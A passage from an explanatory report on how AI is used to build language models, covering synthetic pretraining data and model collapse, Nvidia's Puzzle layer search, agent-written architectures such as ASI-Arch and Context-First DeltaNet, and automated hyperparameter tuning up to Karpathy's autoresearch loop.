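| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 each | 28.9% |

About 70% of the improvement came from the first rewriting, which did not reduce repetition, so a cleaner or more explicit style seems to have helped more than variety did. For the actual training run, Moonshot rewrote each source at most twice.

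DatologyAI applied rewriting much more widely for Trinity Large, an open model from Arcee AI. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens, including about 6.5 trillion from web pages, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code.

### Published shares

Developers in several countries now train on Nvidia's rewritten text. *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean-English model, lists 1 trillion tokens of it in a corpus of 3.46 trillion. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports two passes through Nvidia's question-and-answer set, which made up 4.3% of the training mixture.

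| Model or corpus | Date | Synthetic tokens | Out of | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | September 2023 | 21 billion | 27 billion in the corpus | 78% | *Textbooks Are All You Need II* |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 40% composed, 15% rewritten | All tokens seen in pretraining | 55% | *Phi-4 Technical Report* |
| Nemotron-CC | December 2024 | 1.9 trillion | 6.3 trillion in the corpus | 30% | Su and colleagues |
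| Nemotron-CC-v2 | August 2025 | 2.5 trillion | 5.9 trillion in the corpus | 43% | Nvidia |
| KORMo | October 2025 | At least 1.03 trillion | 3.46 trillion in the corpus | About 30% or more | *KORMo* |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | About 58 billion | All tokens in base training | About 1% | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Solar Open | January 2026 | 4.5 trillion | 19.7 trillion in the corpus | 23% | *Solar Open Technical Report* |
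| Trinity Large | February 2026 | Over 8 trillion | 20 trillion in the mixture | About 40% | Sirovatka and colleagues |

The last two shares assume that the developers used everything they generated exactly once. The share of synthetic text can also be much higher in some phases of training than on average, and it reached 64% in the later phases of Solar Open's training. Nvidia releases much of its data but is less exact about whole models. The model card for Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia (2026) published in March, lists 15.57 trillion tokens in 153 datasets and describes the collection method as a hybrid of "Automated, Human, Synthetic".

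No comparable share appears to be public for the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or for Kimi K2. The table therefore covers mainly open models, and the shares for the most capable systems could be well above or below its range.

### Model collapse

Su and colleagues hope for a "flywheel", in which better models write better data and that data trains better models. The opposite could also happen through model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the previous one's output and loses part of what people originally wrote.

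Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 and published the best-known experiment in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small Meta model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia articles and had it generate a dataset of the same size. They then trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. The text became less varied and then strange. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, the damage was minor.

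A simple example shows how variety disappears. Suppose a program has ten numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 100. It estimates the average and the variance, draws ten new numbers from a bell curve with those values, and starts again. It measures variance as the mean squared distance from the average of its own ten numbers. Ten numbers are always at least as close to their own average as to the true one, so the expected estimate is too small:

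expected variance = (1 − 1/10) × previous variance

If the program uses only the newest ten numbers each time, it loses 10% of the variance in every round. If it keeps all the earlier numbers and adds ten more, the expected loss in round k is only 1/(10k²) of what is left:

| Round | Expected variance, newest numbers only | Expected variance, all numbers kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 81.0 | 87.8 |
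| 5 | 59.0 | 85.9 |
| 10 | 34.9 | 85.2 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 84.5 |

By round 50, only 2% of the numbers in the last column are real, but the variance has almost stopped falling. Larger samples also slow the loss. Replacing the whole set with 1,000 new numbers each round would remove only about 1% of the variance in ten rounds. Rare items are lost more easily. If one page in a thousand mentions some fact, a random sample of 1,000 pages has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained only on that sample can't pass the fact on.

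Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this argument for real models in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They trained small language models on children's stories over several generations. Test loss rose when they replaced the old data with each new synthetic dataset, but not when they added the new dataset to all the earlier data. They conclude that accumulating data avoids collapse rather than just delaying it. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the mathematics to many statistical models. Refitting once on synthetic data alone doubles the variance of an estimate. If the real data stays in the pool, the variance never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its original value.

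*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this by proving that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of collapse. That paper keeps the total amount of data fixed and compares a mixture with real data alone, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues examine whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next. *Position* (2025) disputes the stronger reading and points out that the real share also tends to zero when synthetic data accumulates. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but also constructs others that collapse badly even though the real data remains.

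Nemotron-CC differs greatly from Shumailov's experiment because it keeps the original pages, and its rewriting model works from a real page each time instead of generating text without a source. The theory gives more reason to worry about a company that trains each model mostly on text the previous model wrote from scratch.

### How much synthetic text helps

Controlled studies mostly favor a mixture of synthetic and web text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared many proportions by their loss on held-out text. For rewritten pages, the best mixture was about 30% synthetic and 70% Common Crawl at every scale tested. For question-and-answer text, the best synthetic share fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones. Rewritten text showed no sign of model collapse after one round of training, but mixtures with model-composed textbooks showed some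 of the patterns that the theory of model collapse predicts.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which used a different kind of synthesized document, found the opposite trend: the best synthetic share rose with model size. In runs of around 1 trillion tokens, it was 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion. The larger model wasn't tested above 25%, so its best share may be higher. Together, the two studies don't support a single best percentage for all models.

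Synthetic text may do little when good pages are plentiful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared continued training on 10 billion tokens of Nvidia's best web text, on synthetic questions and answers made from the same documents, and on a mixture. The average scores were 44.0%, 44.1% and 43.9%. The researchers chose the real text, which was slightly better on knowledge and mathematics. A run that short hardly needs to repeat any text, so it doesn't test the main reason for rewriting, which is to avoid repetition.

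### Restating and adding

When a model paraphrases a page about flossing, it supplies the wording, but the information comes from whoever wrote the page. A model can really be called the author of a curriculum only when it also determines what the next model will learn, as it does when it generates a problem and its solution.

Most of Nvidia's synthetic text restates existing text. Rewritten and translated web text makes up 38% of the 6.6 trillion tokens in the August 2025 release. Synthetic code and exercises with worked answers, where models add much more of their own, make up about 8%. Question-and-answer versions of web pages fall between these two groups in how much the model adds, since it chooses the questions but is supposed to find the answers in the passage.

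*Nemotron 3 Nano* describes clearer cases of models adding content. A method called InfiniByte combines a programming problem with a concept from a field such as chemistry to produce several new problems. One model picks the best, and another solves it. For a set of science questions, Nvidia's staff required source documents to be university level, technically correct and rich in reasoning. A large Qwen3 model read a passage from each document and wrote a difficult question inspired by it, then answered the question without seeing the passage. The resulting set has 4.3 million examples and 31.7 billion tokens, equal to about 0.1% of the 25 trillion tokens that Nemotron 3 Nano trained on.

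People chose the subjects and difficulty, and the model wrote the questions and answers. The filters Nvidia describes limit the length of the answers and remove the model's habitual phrases, but do not check whether the answers are correct.

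## Architecture: Nvidia's Puzzle and the agents that propose new designs

Neural architecture search, in which a program chooses the layout of a neural network, is a decade old. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google built a controller, itself a neural network, that wrote out the specification of an image classifier one setting at a time. A program then trained the classifier and used its accuracy as the controller's reward. The best designs could compete with hand-made ones, but finding them took a very large amount of computation, as Jeong, Kim and Kim note in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026). Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, using 800 GPUs at a time, to classify small photographs into ten categories.

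Later methods needed much less computation. Many train one oversized network and test parts of it as candidate designs. Google's MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, two popular families of image models from 2019, came partly from architecture search. But people still chose the set of possible designs, and a search can't find anything outside it. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, a Sony paper by Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), lists results for one standard set. The best design in it classifies 94.37% of the ten-category photographs correctly, compared with 93.97% for an ordinary hand-designed network, so even a perfect search would gain only 0.4 percentage points.

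### Why the Transformer has lasted

Researchers at Google designed the Transformer by hand in 2017, and it still underlies the leading language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to its ability to process a long text in parallel during training and to connect words that are far apart. The older recurrent networks had to read a text one token at a time, which left most of a modern chip idle.

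The main drawback is that each token is compared with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length and quadruples when the length doubles. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that potentially competitive architectures are emerging, and several of them aim to reduce this computation.

A challenger also has to overcome years of investment in software and training methods that suit the Transformer. For example, Nvidia's own program for running language models only supported models with the same number of key and value heads (the parts that store information about earlier tokens) in every attention layer. The company had to rewrite some of the program to run the irregular designs that its search produced.

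### Puzzle: one choice per layer

That search, called *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024), started from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an already trained model with 80 identically designed layers. Developers favor identical layers because they make training stable and easy to scale, but once a model is trained, its layers aren't all equally necessary. Puzzle looks for a more efficient replacement for each one.

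Every layer has two halves: attention, and a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Nvidia's staff wrote this menu:

| Half of the layer | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 8, 4, 2 or 1 key-value heads; a single linear operation; skip it | 6 |
| Feed-forward | Full width; about 87%, 75%, 50%, 25%, 20% or 10% of it; a single linear operation; skip it | 9 |

That gives 6 × 9 = 54 versions of each layer and 54⁸⁰ designs for the whole model, or about 10¹³⁸. Nobody could train even a tiny fraction of them, so the method evaluates each part separately.

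First, Nvidia trained each alternative to imitate the half-layer it might replace. Both received the same input, and the loss was the squared difference between their outputs, divided by the squared size of the original's output. This took only about a billion tokens. Nvidia trained the attention and feed-forward options separately, so it had to train only 11 alternatives per layer, or 880 in all (the originals and the skips need no training), whereas training every combination would have required up to 4,320.

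Next came the scores. A program put one alternative layer into the otherwise unchanged parent and compared the two models' predictions for the next token. If the parent gives each possible token a probability p and the altered model gives it q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL = Σ p · log(p ÷ q)

It is zero when the predictions are identical, and its average over a sample of text measures how much the replacement changes the model's predictions. Nvidia also timed each alternative on the actual chip, because an operation with less arithmetic can still run slowly.

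A solver then picked one version of every layer. Let x(i,j) be 1 if the design uses version j in layer i, and 0 if not. For a batch of b requests, each n tokens long, the problem is to minimize the total damage

Σᵢ Σⱼ damage(i,j) · x(i,j)

subject to four conditions:

- One version per layer: Σⱼ x(i,j) = 1 for every i
- Memory: Σᵢ Σⱼ [weights(i,j) + b · cache(i,j)] · x(i,j) ≤ the memory limit
- Latency: Σᵢ Σⱼ time(i,j,b) · x(i,j) ≤ the time limit
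- Throughput: b · n ÷ Σᵢ Σⱼ time(i,j,b) · x(i,j) ≥ the required tokens per second

The cache stores information about each request's earlier tokens, so it grows with the number of requests. The throughput condition has the choices in its denominator, but rearranging it gives another upper limit on total time. Everything is then a simple sum, and free software finds a good solution in seconds. Nvidia repeated this for different batch sizes.

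A two-layer model with a limit of 12 milliseconds shows why the answer can be lopsided:

| Version | Time | Damage in layer 1 | Damage in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 ms | 0 | 0 |
| Thinned | 6 ms | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Skipped | 0 ms | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Thinning both layers takes 12 milliseconds and does 0.06 of damage. Skipping the first and leaving the second alone takes 10 milliseconds and does 0.05 of damage. Nvidia's real solution was similarly uneven, leaving layers 16 to 42 at full capacity and cutting heavily before and after them.

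Adding up the damage assumes that the replacements don't interact, which is only roughly true. Each one was trained on signals from the original parent, which didn't contain the other replacements' errors. Nvidia therefore finished by training the assembled model to match the parent's predictions and internal signals, a form of distillation. This took 45 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the parent's original training.

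The result, Nemotron-51B, runs on a single H100 chip:

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the parent | 81.66 | 8.93 | 2,975 |
| Nemotron-51B before the final training | 78.39 | 8.67 | 6,472 |
| Nemotron-51B | 80.20 | 8.99 | 6,472 |

These speeds are for short prompts with long answers, where the smaller model had its greatest advantage, at 2.17 times the parent's speed. In the other uses Nvidia timed, the advantage ranged from 1.76 to 2.11 times. Across eleven tests, the smaller model kept 98.4% of the parent's accuracy on average, though only 93.4% on summarizing. Human raters in a blind comparison found the two about equally good. The smaller model's quality fell on texts longer than 64,000 tokens.

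A smaller model is naturally faster, so a more telling comparison is with a model that people designed for the same speed. Bercovich and colleagues made this comparison by using Puzzle to shrink Llama-3.1-8B for a consumer graphics card. The resulting model scored 73.98 on a combination of MMLU and MT-Bench, against 70.36 for Meta's own Llama-3.2-3B, which has almost the same estimated speed. The range of options given to the solver matters here too. When the solver could only skip parts of the 70-billion-parameter model, MMLU before the final training fell from 78.4 to 75.4.

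Puzzle's designs are machine-searched by the definitions used so far. People chose the parent model, the menu, the target chip and the limits, then accepted the resulting model based on its test results.

### Agents that write new layers

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system from Shanghai in which language models write the code for new kinds of linear attention. Linear attention is a family of alternatives to the Transformer's attention that need less computation.

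Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size instead of a growing record of every token. In DeltaNet, the human design that ASI-Arch tried to improve, the memory is a matrix S. Each token supplies a key k, which works like an address, and a value v to store there. The network looks up what the memory currently holds for that key, S·k, and corrects it:

S ← S + β · (v − S·k) · kᵀ

If k has length 1 and β is 0.5, the stored answer moves halfway from its old value to v. Each update takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, so doubling the text only doubles the total computation. However, a small memory inevitably loses some information.

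In every round, ASI-Arch gave OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 a successful earlier design, several others for reference, and relevant notes from a set of about 150 that the team had drawn from 100 research papers. The models explained a proposed change and wrote the code. Other prompts checked the proposal for novelty and errors, fixed bugs and analyzed the results. A program trained each design and gave it this score:

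fitness = ⅓ · (improvement in loss + improvement on tests + a language model's judgment)

The first two terms passed through a function that flattens large gains. The third covered qualities such as elegance, efficiency and novelty, so machines generated these designs and also partly judged them.

The system ran 1,773 experiments with 20-million-parameter models, each trained on 1 billion tokens. Of these designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet on both measurements and the model's judgment. The team retrained about 150 of them with 340 million parameters, and 105 passed. Xu and colleagues call these 105 "state-of-the-art". Finally they trained five with 1.3 billion parameters:

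| Design | Average on 14 tests | Difference from DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (human) | 51.04 | – |
| Gated DeltaNet (human) | 50.46 | −0.58 |
| Mamba2 (human) | 51.38 | +0.34 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 52.01 | +0.97 |
| HierGateNet | 51.79 | +0.75 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 51.61 | +0.57 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 51.48 | +0.44 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 51.11 | +0.07 |

The best gain is nearly three times Mamba2's, but both are small, and one of the five finalists scores below Mamba2. A single test can also change these averages a lot. Gated DeltaNet is a refinement of DeltaNet but scores 0.58 points lower, and 0.47 of that gap comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

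The new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so in the time the new designs took, DeltaNet could have trained on more text and closed some of the gap.

*ASI-Evolve*, which has several of the same authors, reports the same 1,773 rounds, 105 designs and table of results, so it is best read as a second account of the same search, not a replication. The papers disagree about the final training runs, for which Xu and colleagues give 15 billion tokens and *ASI-Evolve* gives 100 billion. The lower figure is more credible because it comes with a count of 30,000 training steps.

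### The same method on data and training algorithms

The new work in *ASI-Evolve* is outside architecture. In one experiment, the system wrote instructions for cleaning 672 billion tokens of academic text from Nemotron-CC. For each category of text, a model listed problems such as leftover web code, proposed a cleaning strategy and tried it on 500 documents. A model then graded 50 before-and-after pairs from 1 to 10, and the system revised the strategy. Cleaning left 504 billion tokens.

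Models with 3 billion parameters averaged 44.1 on 18 tests after training on the cleaned text, compared with 40.2 for the original text and 42.4 for DCLM. Nearly nine-tenths of the gain over the original text came from four multiple-choice tests on which the model trained on that text scored close to chance. On MMLU, for example, the score rose from 27.5 to 46.1. The cleaned text may have taught the model more facts, or it may have helped the model learn how to answer multiple-choice questions. The scores fit both explanations. The HellaSwag score fell by 3 points.

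In the other experiment, the system rewrote GRPO, a popular algorithm for reinforcement learning. GRPO has a model write several answers to a problem and reinforces each one according to how far its score is above the group's average. One of the new algorithms instead compares the answers in pairs and limits the effect of any one difference. It also ignores the updates from a random subset of the most influential tokens, to keep the model from relying too heavily on particular words.

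After 300 rounds, ten algorithms had beaten GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model. Three of them also produced statistically significant gains across all the subjects tested on a 14-billion-parameter model. The best raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 20.0% to 31.7%. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to three or four more correct answers. The score on a larger set of olympiad problems rose less, from 45.9% to 51.0%.

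### A model that writes the menu

Puzzle's solver searches systematically but only among options that people have listed, while ASI-Arch's language models can generate new designs but search less systematically. AgentNAS, which Jeong and colleagues built, combines the two approaches.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 first proposes complete networks for a task, tests each in a short training run, and tries again, for up to 160 attempts. It then divides the best network into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight interchangeable components for each. This allows up to 8²⁰ designs, or about 10¹⁸. A conventional evolutionary algorithm searches this space, again with up to 160 trials. The model therefore generates the starting network and the components, and people designed only the search algorithm.

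Jeong and colleagues tested the system on 17 tasks, including classifying satellite data and heart recordings. It beat the best published result on 11, and Claude's starting network alone did so on 10. The later evolutionary search helped on most tasks, and on one, classifying images projected onto a sphere, it cut the error from 45.1% to 38.7%. These are single runs on networks small enough for an old 11-gigabyte graphics card, so they are weak evidence about language models. We learn more from comparing the stages, since Claude found good designs quickly and then stopped improving on them, while the evolutionary search could still find better combinations of Claude's components.

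### From small models to large ones

Architecture research relies on experiments with small models because they take little compute, but some of the gains disappear in larger models. About 30% of the ASI-Arch designs that advanced to the 340-million-parameter test failed it.

A more recent search made a fairer comparison at the larger size. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) used 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Gated DeltaNet-2, a 2026 successor to DeltaNet. They gave each copy a different scientific background, such as signal filtering or dynamical systems. They used a formula to pick which agent went next, favoring agents with recent successes and those with few attempts. Two other agents reviewed each proposal. In 80 rounds the agents produced 63 designs that reached the testing stage, at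 150 million parameters. All models were trained with the same amount of computation, so a design that needed more computation per token got fewer tokens. The rules also excluded any design that took 1.2 times as long per step as the original.

The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory, a vector that contributes the same information to every lookup. When a prediction is wrong, the vector corrects itself first and the matrix learns whatever error remains. The team then trained the winner with 1.3 billion parameters on 87 billion tokens:

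| Test | Gated DeltaNet-2, 150M | New design, 150M | Gated DeltaNet-2, 1.3B | New design, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Finding facts hidden in a long text | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |

The new design was better overall at both model sizes. At the larger size, though, its 4-point lead in finding hidden facts shrank to 0.4 points, and a slight deficit in common sense became a lead of 1.9 points. The small-model results therefore predicted the overall advantage but not which skills it would come from. The quick test that guided the search also overstated the improvement in fact-finding, which rose from 28.9% to 50.0% on that test, far more than on the full version.

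The evidence for hybrids, which mix different kinds of layer, extends somewhat further. *Composer* (Acun and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that tests hybrids at small scale and enlarges the best. The enlarged hybrids had lower loss than Llama 3.2 at sizes from 350 million to 8 billion parameters and scored up to about 2% higher on tests. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a similar job. According to Scripps AI Enablement's summary, two of the agents' designs beat Llama 3.2 by 2.4% and 3.8% at 1 billion parameters.

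All these runs are small by commercial standards. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives a rough measure of training computation. By that measure, the smaller Olmo 3 took over 350 times as much as Liu and colleagues' largest run, and about 2,000 times as much as ASI-Arch's, if that run used 15 billion tokens. A gain seen in these runs could vanish or grow in a much larger one, but a laboratory would have to risk a great deal of computing time to find out.

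### New ideas and familiar ones

The agents' designs mostly recombine known ideas. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of each component in every ASI-Arch design. It attributed 51.7% to the notes from human papers, 38.2% to lessons from earlier experiments and 10.1% to original ideas. Among the 105 successful designs, original ideas accounted for only 6.6%. A language model's classification is weak evidence for the exact percentages, but the designs fit the pattern. The successful ones concentrate on long-established tools, gates and convolutions, and use fewer exotic mechanisms than the rest.

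Context-First DeltaNet developed similarly. One agent added the vector memory, building on a human paper from earlier in 2026. A second changed how the network addresses it, and a third borrowed a correction from adaptive filtering. The next version updated the matrix first, which improved language modeling but harmed common sense and retrieval. A fourth agent noticed this and reversed the order. None of these steps is a radical invention, but human researchers also make much of their progress this way, and the last was a sensible response to a disappointing experiment.

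Claims of novelty also depend on how novelty is measured. In *From Memorization to Creativity* (Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026), researchers in Würzburg repeatedly trained a language model on the successful image networks it had generated, and counted 455 new architectures. They counted a network as new if its code was less than about 90% similar to earlier code. This test excludes copies but easily admits rearrangements of standard parts. The researchers scored the networks after one pass through the training data and don't claim that any would beat a hand-made design after full training.

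Yoshimura and colleagues at Sony argue that language models are held back by their training data. They found that a model asked to write code for an improved network often reused familiar patterns. In a simpler experiment, every change to an image network replaced one module with another. When Alibaba's Qwen3-8B chose where to make the swap and picked the new module from eight random candidates, the best of 100 networks reached 29.98% accuracy. When both choices were random, the best reached 35.58%.

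The result is striking, but the team describes the search as noisy, and each network trained for only one pass through the data. Using a larger Qwen3 model didn't help. In the team's complete system, versions with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters led to 41.3%, 40.8% and 40.0%, respectively. The best current models are far more capable than any of these and might choose better.

Liu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-6 Astra suggests that the problem hasn't gone away. When they removed the agents' scientific backgrounds, the search found its best design in round 22 and didn't improve on it in the remaining 58. With the backgrounds, the search was still improving in round 68, and its best design gained about twice as much over the starting point. This compares only two runs, but it agrees with AgentNAS, where Claude also stalled early. Some outside source of variety, whether chance, an evolutionary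 algorithm or an assigned specialty, seems to help.

### Machine-made choices in released models

The clearest cases among language models are Nvidia's. Besides Nemotron-51B, the company used Puzzle to make Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B and, from Meta's model with 405 billion parameters, the basis for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B. For the Ultra model, Nvidia's staff asked for answers 1.5 times as fast from a model that would fit on one eight-chip server, and the result kept 99.5% of the parent's accuracy. A simpler version of Puzzle, which gives every layer the same design, cut another Nvidia model from 56 billion parameters to 47 billion. In all of these, a solver determined how much of each layer to keep, or how much to trim them all, but people designed the basic operations and the parent's layout. In a smaller case, an AI tuned the architecture of a helper model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

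No developer appears to have reported using an ASI-Arch design or Context-First DeltaNet in a model offered to the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about their architectures, so agents may have helped design them without outsiders knowing.

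## Hyperparameters and training methods: Karpathy's autoresearch

After choosing a corpus and an architecture, a laboratory has to decide how to train the model. It sets the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size (how many tokens each step averages over), and a dozen or so minor hyperparameters. It also chooses an optimizer, the rule that turns the slopes of the loss into changes in the weights. Programs have chosen some of these settings for well over a decade, and in 2026 language-model agents began rewriting the training code as well.

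### Random search and Bayesian optimization

The simplest automatic method is to try settings at random. With 60 random trials, the chance that at least one lands among the best 5% of all combinations is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, however many settings there are. In 2012 James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio showed that random trials usually beat an evenly spaced grid, because only a few settings matter much in any one problem. A grid of nine trials over two settings tests only three values of each, while nine random trials test nine different values of each.

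Unlike random search, Bayesian optimization uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, call it the standard tool for problems where each trial takes a lot of resources. A surrogate model, typically a Gaussian process, predicts the result of any untried setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a score for how useful the trial would be. The program runs the trial with the highest score, adds the result to its data, refits the surrogate and repeats.

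A common acquisition function is expected improvement. If f* is the lowest loss so far, μ the predicted loss and σ the standard deviation of that prediction, then

EI = (f* − μ) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), with z = (f* − μ) ÷ σ

where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of a standard bell curve. Suppose the best loss so far is 3.00, at a learning rate of 0.001, and the surrogate gives these predictions:

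| Learning rate | Predicted loss | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0012 | 2.99 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 0.003 | 3.02 | 0.10 | 0.031 |
| 0.03 | 3.20 | 0.15 | 0.006 |

The program tries a rate of 0.003, although the surrogate predicts a slightly worse loss there than the best so far. A rate of 0.0012 would probably lower the loss, but only barely, while the prediction at 0.003 is uncertain enough that the loss could be much lower. If the run gives 2.95, that becomes the new f*, and the surrogate's predictions for nearby rates improve too.

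Neither method is practical on a full-size model. Sixty training runs like the one for the larger Olmo 3 model would cost $165 million and take nine years if done one after another on the same chips.

### Extrapolating from small runs

Laboratories therefore tune small models and extrapolate. In a typical scaling law, the loss approaches a floor, and the gap above the floor shrinks by the same factor each time the computation grows tenfold. Suppose the floor is 1.7 and runs of 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations reach losses of 3.30, 2.98 and 2.72. The gap shrinks by a fifth each time, from 1.60 to 1.28 to 1.02, so a run of 10²⁴ operations should reach 1.7 + 1.02 × 0.8⁴, or about 2.12. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes predicting that model's final loss this way, from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

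The same approach works for hyperparameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained many small models with different settings and, in *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), fitted these formulas to the best ones, where C is the number of operations in the run:

learning rate = 0.3118 · C^(−0.125)

batch size in tokens = 0.292 · C^(0.3271)

According to DeepSeek's formulas, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the best learning rate by 25% and roughly doubles the best batch size. For the company's model with 67 billion parameters, the learning-rate formula gives 0.00032, the value DeepSeek used. That training run was tens of thousands of times larger than the runs used to fit the formula. But the numbers are specific to DeepSeek's set-up. Ai2, for example, gave its larger Olmo model a higher peak learning rate than its smaller one.

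The maximal update parametrization, or μP, replaces part of the curve-fitting with theory. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft and OpenAI, described it in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They looked for a way to scale a network so that the best learning rate stays the same as the network gets wider.

Consider one unit in a hidden layer. It multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. The Adam family of optimizers changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, almost regardless of how large the gradient is. These changes tend to push the unit's output in the same direction, so they add up:

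change in output ≈ n · η · (typical size of an input)

Suppose a team tunes a network with a width of 256 and finds that η = 0.004 works best. With inputs of about size 1, each step moves the output by about 256 × 0.004, or 1. At a width of 4,096, 16 times greater, the same rate would move the output by about 16, and training would probably become unstable. Dividing the rate by 16 gives 0.00025, which brings the movement back to about 4,096 × 0.00025, or 1. The team can use that rate without tuning the large network, whose hidden layers have 16², or 256, times as many weights.

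Other parts of the network follow different rules. The embedding table looks up one row for each token and doesn't sum over the width, so its learning rate stays at 0.004. The random starting weights in the hidden layers shrink by only a factor of four, because random numbers partly cancel and the sum of n of them grows with the square root of n. The output layer needs its own correction.

Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the settings they found to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The larger model beat the published results for the original, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the final training run. But the theory deals mainly with width. Depth, batch size and the length of the run need further rules, which people usually find by experiment.

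Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, wrote *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), a small open program for training language models. The user picks the number of layers, and such formulas calculate everything else, including the width, learning rates and length of training. Karpathy has had to revise the formulas. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, he had tuned a batch size of about 500,000 tokens on a 12-layer model, then found that a 26-layer model did better with a million, so he wrote a new formula that sets the batch size from the number of layers.

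### Karpathy's loop

In March 2026 Karpathy released *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), in which a coding agent such as Claude or Codex runs the experiments. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the results, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the model, optimizer and training loop, all of which the agent may change. The third is a page of plain-English instructions written by a person.

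The agent edits the training file, trains a small model for exactly five minutes on one chip, and measures the model's bits per byte on text held out from training. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it discards the change. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. Because every run takes the same time, a bigger model can be compared with a faster one, and the design the agent finds is the best for five minutes of training on that particular chip.

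Karpathy had already run a private version for two days on a 12-layer nanochat model. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 helpful changes, a success rate of about 3%. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster.

The leaderboard makes it possible to check that gain. It records how long eight H100 chips take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on a set of 22 tests. The agent's changes cut the time for a 24-layer model from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Seven identical runs before the changes scored between 0.251 and 0.268, with an average of 0.257. Five runs with the changes averaged 0.269 after less training, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. The changes still helped when the number of layers doubled to 24, though a 24-layer nanochat is tiny by commercial standards.

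People had found larger speedups. A few days earlier, a contributor's suggestion to switch to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset had cut training time by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Automation contributed to that gain too, because Nvidia had used a search algorithm to choose the mixture of text in ClimbMix.

Critics told Karpathy that he had reinvented AutoML, the older field of automated machine learning. He replied that neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. The agent's early changes did mostly resemble ordinary tuning. In a second round, Karpathy told it to look for ideas in a related project, and the training time fell to 1.65 hours. Two of the new changes altered the architecture. One, called smear, mixes some of the previous token's information into each token. The agent wrote the code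 for these changes, but people had already published the ideas.

By the definitions used so far, the agent's changes are machine-generated. Karpathy set the goal, and a fixed test accepted or rejected each experiment. People still decide what enters nanochat, and the leaderboard's rules let them reject an improvement that makes the code too long or esoteric.

### Agents against classical optimizers

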